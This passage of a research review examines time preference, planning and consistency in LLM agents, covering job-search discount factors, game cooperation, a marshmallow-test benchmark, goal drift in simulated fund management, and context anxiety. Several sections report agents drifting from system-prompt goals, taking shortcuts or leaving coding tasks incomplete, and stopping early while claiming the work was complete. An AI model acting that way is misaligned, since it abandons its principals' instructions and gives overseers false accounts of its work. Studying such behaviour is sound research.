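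The same formula also gives δ when a worker's threshold is known. If the threshold is 60, refusing an offer of 60 costs the worker 20 today for an expected improvement of 8 a day, so δ/(1 − δ) is 20/8 and δ is about 0.71.

### Thresholds in open-weight models

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models were Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, OLMo 2, Gemma 3, Phi 4 and two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason before answering. All date from 2025 or earlier.

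The researchers told the model that it was an unemployed worker who wanted to maximise lifetime income. They specified the unemployment benefit, the average and spread of job offers, the daily chance of dying, and one offer to accept or refuse. They repeated this with many offers and many combinations of the other numbers. The model never went through a search. Each answer was a reply to a single prompt that described the future, so the experiment is more like a questionnaire than the word "sequential" implies.

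Real answers don't switch cleanly from refusal to acceptance at one wage. Cook and colleagues counted a model as having a usable threshold only if its answers passed three tests:

- A pattern with a switching point described the answers better than a constant chance of accepting, after a penalty for the extra complexity.
- The model accepted more often above the switching point than below it.
- The model made errors less than half the time on each side of the switching point.

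Gemma 3, the largest of the eight models, passed nearly every time. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost any offer and usually failed. Even a usable threshold may not yield a discount factor, because no amount of impatience explains accepting a wage below the benefit. The researchers estimated a discount factor for 874 of Gemma 3's 1,080 thresholds, but for only 324 of Phi 4 Reasoning's 758. Both reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version, which had estimates for 700 of its 1,029 thresholds.

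The average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8 per period. They varied widely within each model, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 in nearly every case. A period in the job-search prompt is one day, so at a factor of 0.8, a dollar due in a week is worth 21 cents today, whereas Qwen3-8B's questionnaire score implied a value of about 99 cents.

Cook and colleagues expected the models to be impatient, because developers train models to give satisfying answers quickly. But the goal in the prompt was to earn the highest lifetime income, and a worker with that goal discounts the future only for the chance of dying. If that chance is 5% a day, the right discount factor is 0.95 and the right threshold in the example above is 80. A model that accepts 52 may be impatient, or it may have solved the problem badly.

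A rule of thumb could also explain much of the variation. Suppose a model accepts any offer above the average, which is 50 in the example. Its implied discount factor would be 0.71 with a benefit of 20 but 0.29 with a benefit of 45, even though the rule takes no account of the future. A model with stable patience would have about the same discount factor whatever the benefit. The published estimates partly fit the rule-of-thumb explanation. For four of the seven models with estimates (Mistral Small 3.2 and all three versions of Phi 4), the implied discount factor fell with higher benefits and rose with higher average offers.

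### The same problem as an asset sale

In early tests, many of the models immediately recognised the prompt as McCall's search problem. Cook and colleagues worried that the models were recalling a textbook solution, so they wrote two more versions with nearly the same mathematics and no mention of jobs. In the asset version, the model owns a financial instrument that pays a regular dividend, and buyers offer a different regular payment for it. In the market version, the model sells a single good and has a reserve price.

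Four models looked more patient with the job wording than with the asset wording. The difference in the discount factor was 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1, 0.24 for Gemma 3, 0.20 for Phi 4 Reasoning and 0.15 for Mistral Small 3.2. But OLMo 2 and Phi 4 looked much less patient with the job wording, by 0.52 and 0.38, and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus showed no difference.

The researchers suggest that most of the models are naturally less patient than they appear in the job version, because knowing the textbook job-search model raises their thresholds. For OLMo 2 and Phi 4, that knowledge would have to lower the thresholds instead. An explanation that allows for both effects is hard to test, and the researchers accept that there may be other explanations. Recall of job-search theory also can't easily explain why Phi 4's discount factor was 0.34 lower in the market version than in the asset version, since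 neither version mentions jobs.

Other attempts to change the models' patience had mixed results. Assigned personas explained at most 6% of the variation in the models' answers. Steering the models' activations moved Phi 4's discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3.

### The chance that the game will end

If the search may end on any day with probability p, the worker's effective discount factor is δ(1 − p). In the example, a perfectly patient worker should lower their threshold from 80 to 65 when the daily chance of ending rises from 5% to 20%.

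Most of the models barely reacted to the chance of ending. When it rose by one standard deviation, seven of the eight models changed their thresholds by less than two units, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The eighth, OLMo 2, changed its threshold by 5.6 units in the wrong direction. A similar rise in the average offer moved the thresholds by 24 to 48 units.

A very impatient worker would also react only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same increase from 5% to 20% lowers the threshold only from 51 to 49. The reaction would be even smaller if the experiment used a narrow range of chances. But the models' lack of response to the chance also fits the rule of thumb, which is a reason to doubt that they considered the future at all.

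In a different game, some models do react to the stated chance that play will end. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Before each move, the prompt stated the chance that the match would end after that round.

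Defecting gains 2 points now but may lead the other player to stop cooperating later. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is the effective discount factor, and defecting is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is the better choice only if d is at least 0.5. A patient player should therefore cooperate when the chance that the game ends after each round is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%, since d is then at most 0.25.

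Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when the game had a 10% chance of ending, 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time at the same three probabilities. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed during the 10% tournament but not during the 25% one. Gemini's drop from 85% to 77% may therefore mean little, but the drop to 2% is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when future rounds were least likely, so its cooperation is a poor measure of its patience.

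### Cooperating until the last round

Newer models show a pattern that could be mistaken for a preference reversal. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on various games, including ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate was 87% in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and fell to zero in the tenth.

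A player who plans ahead would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because defecting earlier puts later cooperation at risk and no rounds follow the tenth. A model that intended to do this from the start has kept to its plan. To find a reversal, an experimenter would have to ask the model in the first round what it wanted to do in the tenth, and then see it do something else.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when patience is no reason to cooperate because no rounds follow. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, which could reflect impatience, pessimism about its opponents or a habit of treating each round as a separate game. A discount factor calculated from how often these models cooperate would mix patience with these other influences.

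### Impatience or short planning

An agent can care about the future as much as the present and still act impatiently because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a worker in the job-search example doesn't discount at all but considers only the next few days. If the worker counts only today and tomorrow, they accept any offer above 49, which looks like a discount factor of 0.41. Counting five days raises the threshold to about 62 and the apparent discount factor to 0.75, and counting ten days raises them to 71 and 0.88. Planning over two to five days would therefore be enough to produce many of the discount factors that Cook and colleagues found, without any discounting.

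The right fix depends on which of these cases applies. A better planner, or a tool that calculates the value of waiting, would help an agent that plans too few steps ahead, but not one that calculates correctly and still prefers the quick reward.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two statistically. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games of one to five rounds. Players contributed to a shared benefit in the first game, contributed to avoid a possible loss in the second, and drew on a shared resource that could collapse in the third. The partner was a simple program, and the prompt disclosed its rule, such as copying the model's previous move. A choice could therefore affect later rounds, and the model didn't have to guess how its partner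 would respond.

Their formula for predicting a choice has separate terms for discounting and for failing to plan. The discount factor δ reduces the weight of each later round whenever the model looks ahead. The planning term ω is the probability that the model considers only the current round. Other terms allow for imprecise choices, a habit of repeating the last move, and lapses in which the model picks at random.

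If a contribution costs one token now and returns B tokens next round, an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 always contributes when B is above 1.67 and never when it is below. A patient agent that looks ahead in only 60% of its decisions contributes 60% of the time for any B above 1. Both agents give the next round an average weight of 0.6, but an experimenter can distinguish them by varying B and repeating each choice. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times.

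The paper reports mainly on social and environmental preferences. It accounts for discounting and planning so that short-sighted choices aren't mistaken for selfish ones. Across the three games, the full formula predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning and almost no randomness. The simpler formula leaves out discounting, short planning, repetition and lapses all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. The paper also warns that fitting everything together doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences can be uniquely separated from how well it decides.

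The study also compared the models' play with their answers to 15 sets of choice questions, ten of them established tests and five designed for the study. All three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own in their answers, but gave it almost no weight in the games. The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so a short planning horizon can't fully explain it. None of the 15 sets measured patience, so the finding doesn't show that a patience questionnaire would fail to predict how an agent behaves in a task, but it is a reason to check before relying on one.

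Imperfect foresight can even look like hyperbolic discounting. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) studied perfectly patient agents whose estimates of future rewards get noisier the further away the reward is. The noisier the estimate, the less a sensible agent relies on it and the more it relies on the average value of such rewards. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay D, the weight on the estimate follows the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kD), where k is the noise variance per unit of delay divided by the variance of the rewards themselves.

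These agents can also reverse their preferences, because their estimates improve as a reward gets closer. The reversal comes from new information, so it isn't time-inconsistent, and the agents have no wish to commit themselves in advance. A coding agent that abandons a plan halfway through may likewise have a better estimate of what the remaining steps will achieve.

### Why one discount factor cannot reveal a reversal

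Cook and colleagues fitted a single discount factor that stays the same at every delay, as did Abels and colleagues. An agent with such a factor discounts exponentially, so its preferences never reverse. Because the method assumes time consistency, a low estimate can be evidence of impatience but not of time inconsistency.

The assumption can hide a large present bias. The table compares three workers in the job-search example who accept nearly the same offers. The present-biased worker is naive, meaning they expect to follow today's plan tomorrow.

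| Worker | Lowest offer accepted today | Lowest offer they plan to accept tomorrow | Fitted constant discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.73) | 61 | 61 | 0.73 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.5, δ = 0.8) | 61 | 65 | 0.73 |
| Patient, but plans only five days ahead | 62 | 59 | 0.75 |

The present-biased worker plans to refuse an offer of 63 tomorrow, but accepts it when tomorrow comes. The short-sighted worker plans to accept an offer of 60 tomorrow, because by then only four of the five days they are considering will remain. When tomorrow comes, they look five days ahead again and refuse. Accept-or-refuse answers about today's offer can't distinguish between these workers, whose fitted discount factors are almost the same.

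Economists have a similar problem with data on people. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that choices can't identify even a constant discount factor without further assumptions. One remedy is to find a variable that changes a person's future prospects but not their payoff today, and see whether their choice changes with it. In the job-search prompt, the chance of dying is such a variable, and most of the models' thresholds hardly changed with it.

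Present bias is even harder to measure this way. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) showed that choices made over time can usually identify both beta and delta under such assumptions. But the estimates tend to be imprecise because such data doesn't capture preference reversals well.

An experimenter can ask a language model for its plan. Job search suits this because every day of the search looks the same, so a fresh session given tomorrow's prompt would face the same question as today's. Cook and colleagues' experiment would need only one more question, asking whether the worker would want to accept a given offer if it came tomorrow. A model is present-biased if it states a preference for refusing 63 tomorrow but accepts 63 today. The question should ask for the model's preference rather than its prediction,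 because a sophisticated agent would correctly predict that it will accept the offer despite preferring to refuse it.

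## Agents asked to wait minute by minute for a larger reward

The job-search experiment used single prompts, but *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) had agents face the same decision at every step. It adapted the marshmallow test, which psychologists at Stanford developed for preschool children around 1970. A child sits in a room with a marshmallow and can eat it at any time, but gets a second one for waiting, usually 15 minutes.

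The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model. The minutes were simulated. At each of about 20 steps, the agent received a message that another minute had passed and had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting until the end earned 2.

Some agents had to play a child, an adult or a senior, and others had no assigned age. Some prompts also said that the agent craved sweets, liked them or felt neutral about them, while others gave no attitude toward sweets. Agents were alone or in groups of six that saw one another's choices. They could ask themselves questions before answering, and in half the conditions they had to. The experiment covered 64 combinations of these settings in 19,200 runs.

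At the first opportunity, 12.5% of the agents ate. By the end 24.1% had eaten, and the other 75.9% had earned the second marshmallow.

The paper also reports a median time to eat of 14.8 steps, but agents did not typically give in near the end. Three-quarters never ate, so there is no median time for the whole group. More than half of those that did eat ate at the first step, so that is their median. The 14.8 is probably an average of medians from separate conditions, since it lies midway between 14.41 for agents in groups and 15.22 for agents alone.

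The average wait, coincidentally also 14.8 steps, is more useful. The agents that lasted all 19 steps account for 14.4 of it (0.759 × 19). That leaves about 0.4 for the rest, so the agents that waited at first and ate later must have lasted only two or three steps on average.

### Personas, company and self-questioning

Manakina and colleagues compared the conditions by their hazard, the chance that an agent gives in and eats at a given step if it has waited until then. Personas had by far the largest effect. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at each step by 66 compared with playing an adult. If an adult had a 1% chance of eating at some step, a child would have a 40% chance. Playing a senior multiplied the odds by 7.6, and personas that were neutral about sweets had 97% lower odds than those that craved them. When the prompt gave neither an age nor an attitude to sweets, almost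 every agent waited to the end.

Being in a group made much less difference. Seeing the others' choices made agents somewhat more likely to stop waiting in any given minute, but 75.4% of agents in groups waited to the end, compared with 76.3% of those alone.

Requiring agents to question themselves made them less patient, although the researchers had expected such scaffolding to help. The share that ate rose from 22.3% to 25.8%, and about two-thirds of this increase came at the first opportunity. The researchers suggest that the questions drew attention to the temptation.

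*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports results for eight models on the task. The Gemini runs are probably the same ones, since both papers report 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of Gemini agents that ate. The other seven models were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, all far weaker than the best models of December 2026. Overall, about one run in six ended early. Personas again had large effects and company had almost none, while compulsory self-questioning raised the odds of eating by only 10%.

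### Why discounting can't explain giving in later

An agent that waits at the first step appears to value two marshmallows in 20 minutes above one now. A minute later it faces the same choice with a shorter wait, so waiting should look better. The table shows how much the two marshmallows are worth to three discounters as the wait runs down. One marshmallow now is always worth 1.

| Discounter | 20 minutes left | 10 minutes left | 1 minute left |
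|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.97 per minute) | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.04 per minute) | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| Beta-delta (β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 per minute) | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.39 |

All three wait at the start and have a stronger reason to wait at every later step. The reason to wait grows in this way under any discount function that falls with delay. The smaller reward is available from the first step, so it can't come any nearer. An agent that gives extra weight to immediate rewards has already applied that weight when it first decides to wait.

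An agent that discounts future rewards also wouldn't plan at the start to eat at minute five, because the same marshmallow is worth more if eaten right away. Adding a fixed penalty for each minute of waiting doesn't explain eating at minute five either, since the remaining penalty shrinks as the remaining wait gets shorter.

The argument holds only if the agent knows when the wait will end, and the prompts seem clear enough about this. In the prompts Bogdanov and colleagues quote, the rules offer two marshmallows for waiting 20 minutes, and later messages count the time in the form "Minute 1 of 20 has passed".

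The 12.5% of agents that ate at once may have been impatient, which is compatible with consistent preferences. The other 11.6%, which waited and then gave in, look time-inconsistent, but present bias can't be the reason.

### What else could make an agent give in

Random error is a plausible explanation for early eating, partly because an agent can't undo eating by mistake, whereas one that waits by mistake can still eat a minute later. With a 1% chance of eating by mistake at each step, 17% of agents would eat within 19 steps.

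But most of the eating came early, and if every agent had the same error rate, it would be spread over the whole run. A mixture of agents fits better. If a quarter of them had a 50% chance of eating at each step and the rest always waited, 12.5% would eat at the first step, 25% would eat in all, and the average wait would be 14.75 steps. The actual figures were 12.5%, 24.1% and 14.8 steps.

None of these imaginary agents reverses its preference. A coin-tosser that reaches the sixth step is as likely to eat then as it was at the first, and the hazard for the whole group falls only because the coin-tossers drop out. The real agents can't have divided this neatly, since playing a senior or craving sweets also raised the risk of eating. But the example shows that many agents can eat early and few later without any of them changing their minds.

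Role-play probably explains why some agents waited so much less reliably than others. Coletta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, had already prompted a language model to act like a two-year-old who takes one candy immediately and a five-year-old who waits for more. In the companion study, agents playing children mostly gave impulse or craving as their reason for eating (54%), while those playing seniors mostly weighed costs and benefits (64%). Agents without personas nearly always waited, which also suggests that the personas caused most of the failures.

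The stated reasons also changed over the run. Impulse fell from 43% of explanations in the first few minutes to 16% in the last few, while fatigue rose to 20% and cost-benefit reasoning to 42%. A cost-benefit argument for eating at minute 14 makes little sense, because waiting is more worthwhile then than at any earlier point. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing how people write about self-control rather than running out of some resource.

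The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small are harder to explain, because their hazard rose again between minutes 14 and 19, when the second marshmallow was only a few minutes away. The models may have been imitating a tired person. The length of the prompt could also be responsible, since it included the history of the run and grew with every step. An experimenter could test the second explanation by starting a fresh agent at minute 14 with no history.

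The history also makes a long wait weaker evidence of patience, since an agent may just be repeating its earlier answers.

Social influence can explain only a minority of the cases in which agents gave in. Agents in groups cited the others' behaviour in just 5% of their explanations, and agents on their own gave in almost as often as those in groups.

Doubt about the reward affects how long children wait in the original test. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* reports that children waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition, but only 535 or 394 seconds after failed commitments, depending on the outcome. But an agent that doubts the promise from the start should eat right away. Doubt could explain why an agent waits first and eats later only if it grew during the wait, and an agent alone in the room learned nothing that made the promise less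 credible.

### When it makes sense to stop waiting

The argument changes if nobody knows when the reward will come. Someone waiting for a bus may reasonably give up after half an hour, because the long wait suggests that the bus has broken down. McGuire and Kable (2011) tested whether people adjust how long they wait based on what the delay suggests, in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*.

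Forty adults recruited at a New Jersey shopping mall watched a light on a screen and earned 15 cents if they waited until it went out. At any moment, they could instead take 1 cent and start again with a new light. The session lasted ten minutes, so waiting on a slow light left less time for other lights.

For half the participants, each delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12 seconds. The expected remaining wait shrank from 6 seconds at the start to 2 seconds after 8 seconds of waiting, and the best strategy was never to quit. The other half faced a mixture of short and very long delays. Their median remaining wait was 3.6 seconds at the start, but rose to 12.3 seconds if they had already waited 3.6 seconds without payment. The best strategy was to wait about 2 seconds and then take the cent.

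Participants had to learn this from experience. When the remaining wait shrank, 17 of the 20 nearly always kept waiting once they had begun, but people gave up much more often when it grew. A later experiment, *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, found that the chance of quitting at any moment was about three times as high when the remaining wait grew as when it shrank.

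Someone who starts waiting and then takes the cent may be responding to new information rather than losing self-control, because the time that has passed affects how much longer they should expect to wait. McGuire and Kable applied the same idea to the marshmallow test in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, since children in the famous versions of the test didn't know how long the experimenter would be gone.

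The marshmallow agents had a countdown, so uncertainty about the length of the wait can't justify their quitting early. For a working agent, it often could. A coding agent that stops waiting for a test run may have inferred that the run is stuck, and a reader can't tell this from impatience if the log shows only that the agent waited and then quit.

An experimenter could give the agents in the marshmallow test the same reason to quit by removing the countdown and letting them learn how long waits usually last. If they quit more often only when having waited a long time predicts a longer wait ahead, they are responding to information. If they quit just as often when the end is near, noise or role-play is the more likely cause.

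### A version that could show a reversal

A test for present bias has to start with both rewards in the future. Moving the single marshmallow to minute 10 wouldn't be enough, because two marshmallows at minute 20 are too large a reward. All three discounters in the table would plan to wait for them, and at minute 10 would still value them at more than one marshmallow.

Suppose instead that the agent can have 10 marshmallows at minute 10 or 13 at minute 20. It states a nonbinding preference at minute 0 and makes the real choice at minute 10. Each cell in this table gives the value of the 10 marshmallows, then that of the 13.

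| Discounter | At minute 0 | At minute 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.4 against 7.1 | 10 against 9.6 | Takes the 10, as planned |
| Hyperbolic | 7.1 against 7.2 | 10 against 9.3 | Plans to wait, then takes the 10 |
| Beta-delta | 6.3 against 7.4 | 10 against 8.2 | Plans to wait, then takes the 10 |

This design resembles the Berkeley experiment on work, in which people chose in advance and again on the day. It also treats errors fairly, because the agent makes one real choice instead of having a new chance to err every minute, and random switches can go in either direction. The larger reward should vary between runs, since an agent with a different discount rate might reverse its preference when that reward is 12 or 15 but not when it is 13.

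The agents should have no persona, because the result would otherwise partly reflect the character. At minute 10, some should see the whole transcript and others only the current offer. If only the agents with the transcript reverse their preference, the accumulated text is a more likely cause than the nearness of the reward.

Researchers could also let the agent rule out the smaller reward in advance. *Conquering the inner couch potato* describes a task that gave people this option before waits of 4 to 10 seconds, during which the smaller reward otherwise stayed on the screen. An agent might also use the option because it expects to make random mistakes, so researchers would need to compare its choice with how often it switches in each direction.

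## Agents that move away from their instructions during long tasks

The agents in the marshmallow experiment had one simple task and a countdown. On a longer task, an agent can also break an earlier plan because it has begun to pursue a different goal. This goal drift differs from a preference for reaching the same goal sooner.

### A fund manager with two goals

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage a simulated investment fund. These models are all far weaker than the best models of December 2026. Each step represented one trading quarter, when the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell shares. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, gave the agent one of two goals: to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it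 invested in. Each share suited only one of these goals.

In one version, messages pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 quarters. Investors complained by email, news articles praised competitors, and colleagues sent distracting technical questions. Once the agent started to drift, further articles praised its new strategy. No message directly told it to change its goal.

The researchers compared each of these runs with a baseline run without the messages. If the agent put 80% of its available money into shares that suited its goal in the baseline run but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

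All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

This version is poor evidence of time inconsistency because the messages contain new information. An agent that wants to serve the fund's investors might reasonably change course when they complain. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which fits this explanation.

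Another version comes closer to testing whether an agent breaks a plan. The agent was instructed in its system prompt to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the second lasted ten quarters. Some runs had no pressuring messages, so an agent that kept its high-emission shares in those runs departed from a plan it had seen from the start.

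GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always kept to the plan, even in runs of more than 100,000 tokens with messages pressuring it in the second phase. Its new investments never drifted in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few old shares. The other models also failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong ones.

The experiment can't show that the agents discounted later rewards, because it never offered them a choice between an earlier reward and a later one. Present bias could in principle explain the failures to sell, since selling is work that an agent might put off. In that case, agents with more complicated portfolios should have sold less, but the researchers found that complexity alone didn't explain the failures.

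### Copying what is already in the record

A longer first phase gave the agent more text to read and more examples of itself pursuing profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so the amount of text was not the main cause.

They then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The agents drifted more when the record contained more of these strings. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their own record. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent that copies random strings can't trade, and the models that drifted more in this test were not reliably the ones that drifted more in the original experiment.

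If copying is the cause, the agent's behaviour changes because of what it has read, not because a reward is closer. Clearing the record should then help, but an agent with present bias would still prefer the immediate reward.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Newer models mostly resist the pressure that moved the older ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without extended reasoning. They scored the whole portfolio from 0 (all of it suited the instructed goal) to 1 (none of it did). Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very close to 0.

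The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

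Recovery was harder when GPT-4o mini's record included a planned change of goal after 32 quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0 within ten quarters. Most other models invested new money correctly but kept shares that GPT-4o mini had bought for the earlier goal.

None of the newer models had made the plan that GPT-4o mini abandoned, so their drift is not a preference reversal. It is still a practical problem, because a developer might switch models halfway through a task or have one agent take over from another.

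Copying its own past actions can also make an agent too consistent. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, after which the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. The failure to switch differs from present bias, which would make an agent abandon an earlier choice rather than persist with it.

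The results also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered after taking over GPT-4o mini's record, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. This evidence is preliminary because each experiment had only five runs.

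### Six changes of mind within one decision

A model's preferred action can also change while it is reasoning about a single step. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it received the whole grid and reasoned in writing about whether to go left, right, up or down.

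The researchers cut the model's reasoning off at many points, forced it to choose a move, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They did this 98,310 times across 1,276 decisions, or about 77 times per decision. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The model gave its final move an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

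Nothing in the grid changed during this time, but working out a route also produces information, so the switches may be responses to new information. A forced answer halfway through is also more like a provisional guess than a plan.

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model six questions about the current state of the grid. Of 682 changes in the model's preferred move, only 14 came with a change in the correctness of any answer, so corrected facts explain few of the switches. But the questions didn't ask about the best route, so the model may have been making progress, or mistakes, that its answers didn't reveal.

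As in the trading simulation, the model's preference depended partly on the text that came before it. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct. This changed the preferred move in every case where the probability of the model's eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

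An experimenter comparing a planning answer with a follow-up answer should therefore let the model finish reasoning both times. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake a difference caused by unfinished reasoning for a preference reversal.

### Hurrying near the end of the context

Some agents rush to finish when they seem to be running out of context. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, called this "context anxiety". *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context was nearly full, even with plenty left. The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens remained.

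An agent that hurries near a real limit can be consistent, like a person who plans in advance to use a quick fix the night before a deadline. An agent that misjudges how much room it has left may still be following its plan, but acting on a false belief. It departs from the plan only if it cuts corners while knowing that it still has room to do the full job.

Cognition's remedy suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a false belief about how close it was to its token limit. The company gave the model a context window of a million tokens but stopped it from using more than 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. This made the limit seem further away but left the task the same length, so it shouldn't have affected an agent that was just impatient to finish. But Cognition published no measurements of this effect.

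In a post on software for long-running agents, Anthropic likewise describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending its work early. Summarising the history was not enough to prevent this, but starting a new agent with handover notes was. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this.

Models can also give up because they expect a task to be too long. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 12 disks require 4,095. The researchers judged all the puzzles short enough to solve within the models' limits. They counted a failure as "context anxiety" if the model gave up and blamed a lack of room or capacity.

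| Model | Share of failures due to context anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did fairly well on the puzzles despite its reputation for hurrying in coding tasks. One possible reason is that each puzzle began with an almost empty context, while a coding agent may already have filled most of its context window.

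Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Models overestimated by 24% when their answers expressed worry about the tokens needed, and underestimated by 19% otherwise. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had finished, and divided it by the number of tokens the model had used. A model that gives up early uses few tokens, so giving up could itself produce a high ratio.

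*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a real token limit. The agents answered questions from a large collection of documents and could replace old parts of their history with summaries. When the limit was 64,000 tokens, they received a warning as they approached it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarized and continued, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and gave its answer.

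Claude Opus 5.5 could have made a summary instead of answering at that point. Answering would be sensible if the only alternative were to run out of room, but with tight limits the model scored lower than when the software summarised its history automatically. This looks more like poor use of a tool than a change in the model's preferences.

Some models also summarised to save space long before they needed to. The instructions normally told them to consider summarising only once they had used 85% of the available context. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs during training, which may have taught it to save space. An agent with such a habit could save space throughout a task without ever reversing a preference.

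### Stopping with time left

Agents that stop early usually have most of their time left and are not responding to a deadline. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs of seven models on research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent chose to stop, typically after using 32% of its time. GPT-5.5 stopped by choice in 97% of its runs and GLM-5.2 in 38%. When agents chose to stop, they claimed in 87% of their closing messages that the work was complete and mentioned time in only 3.4%.

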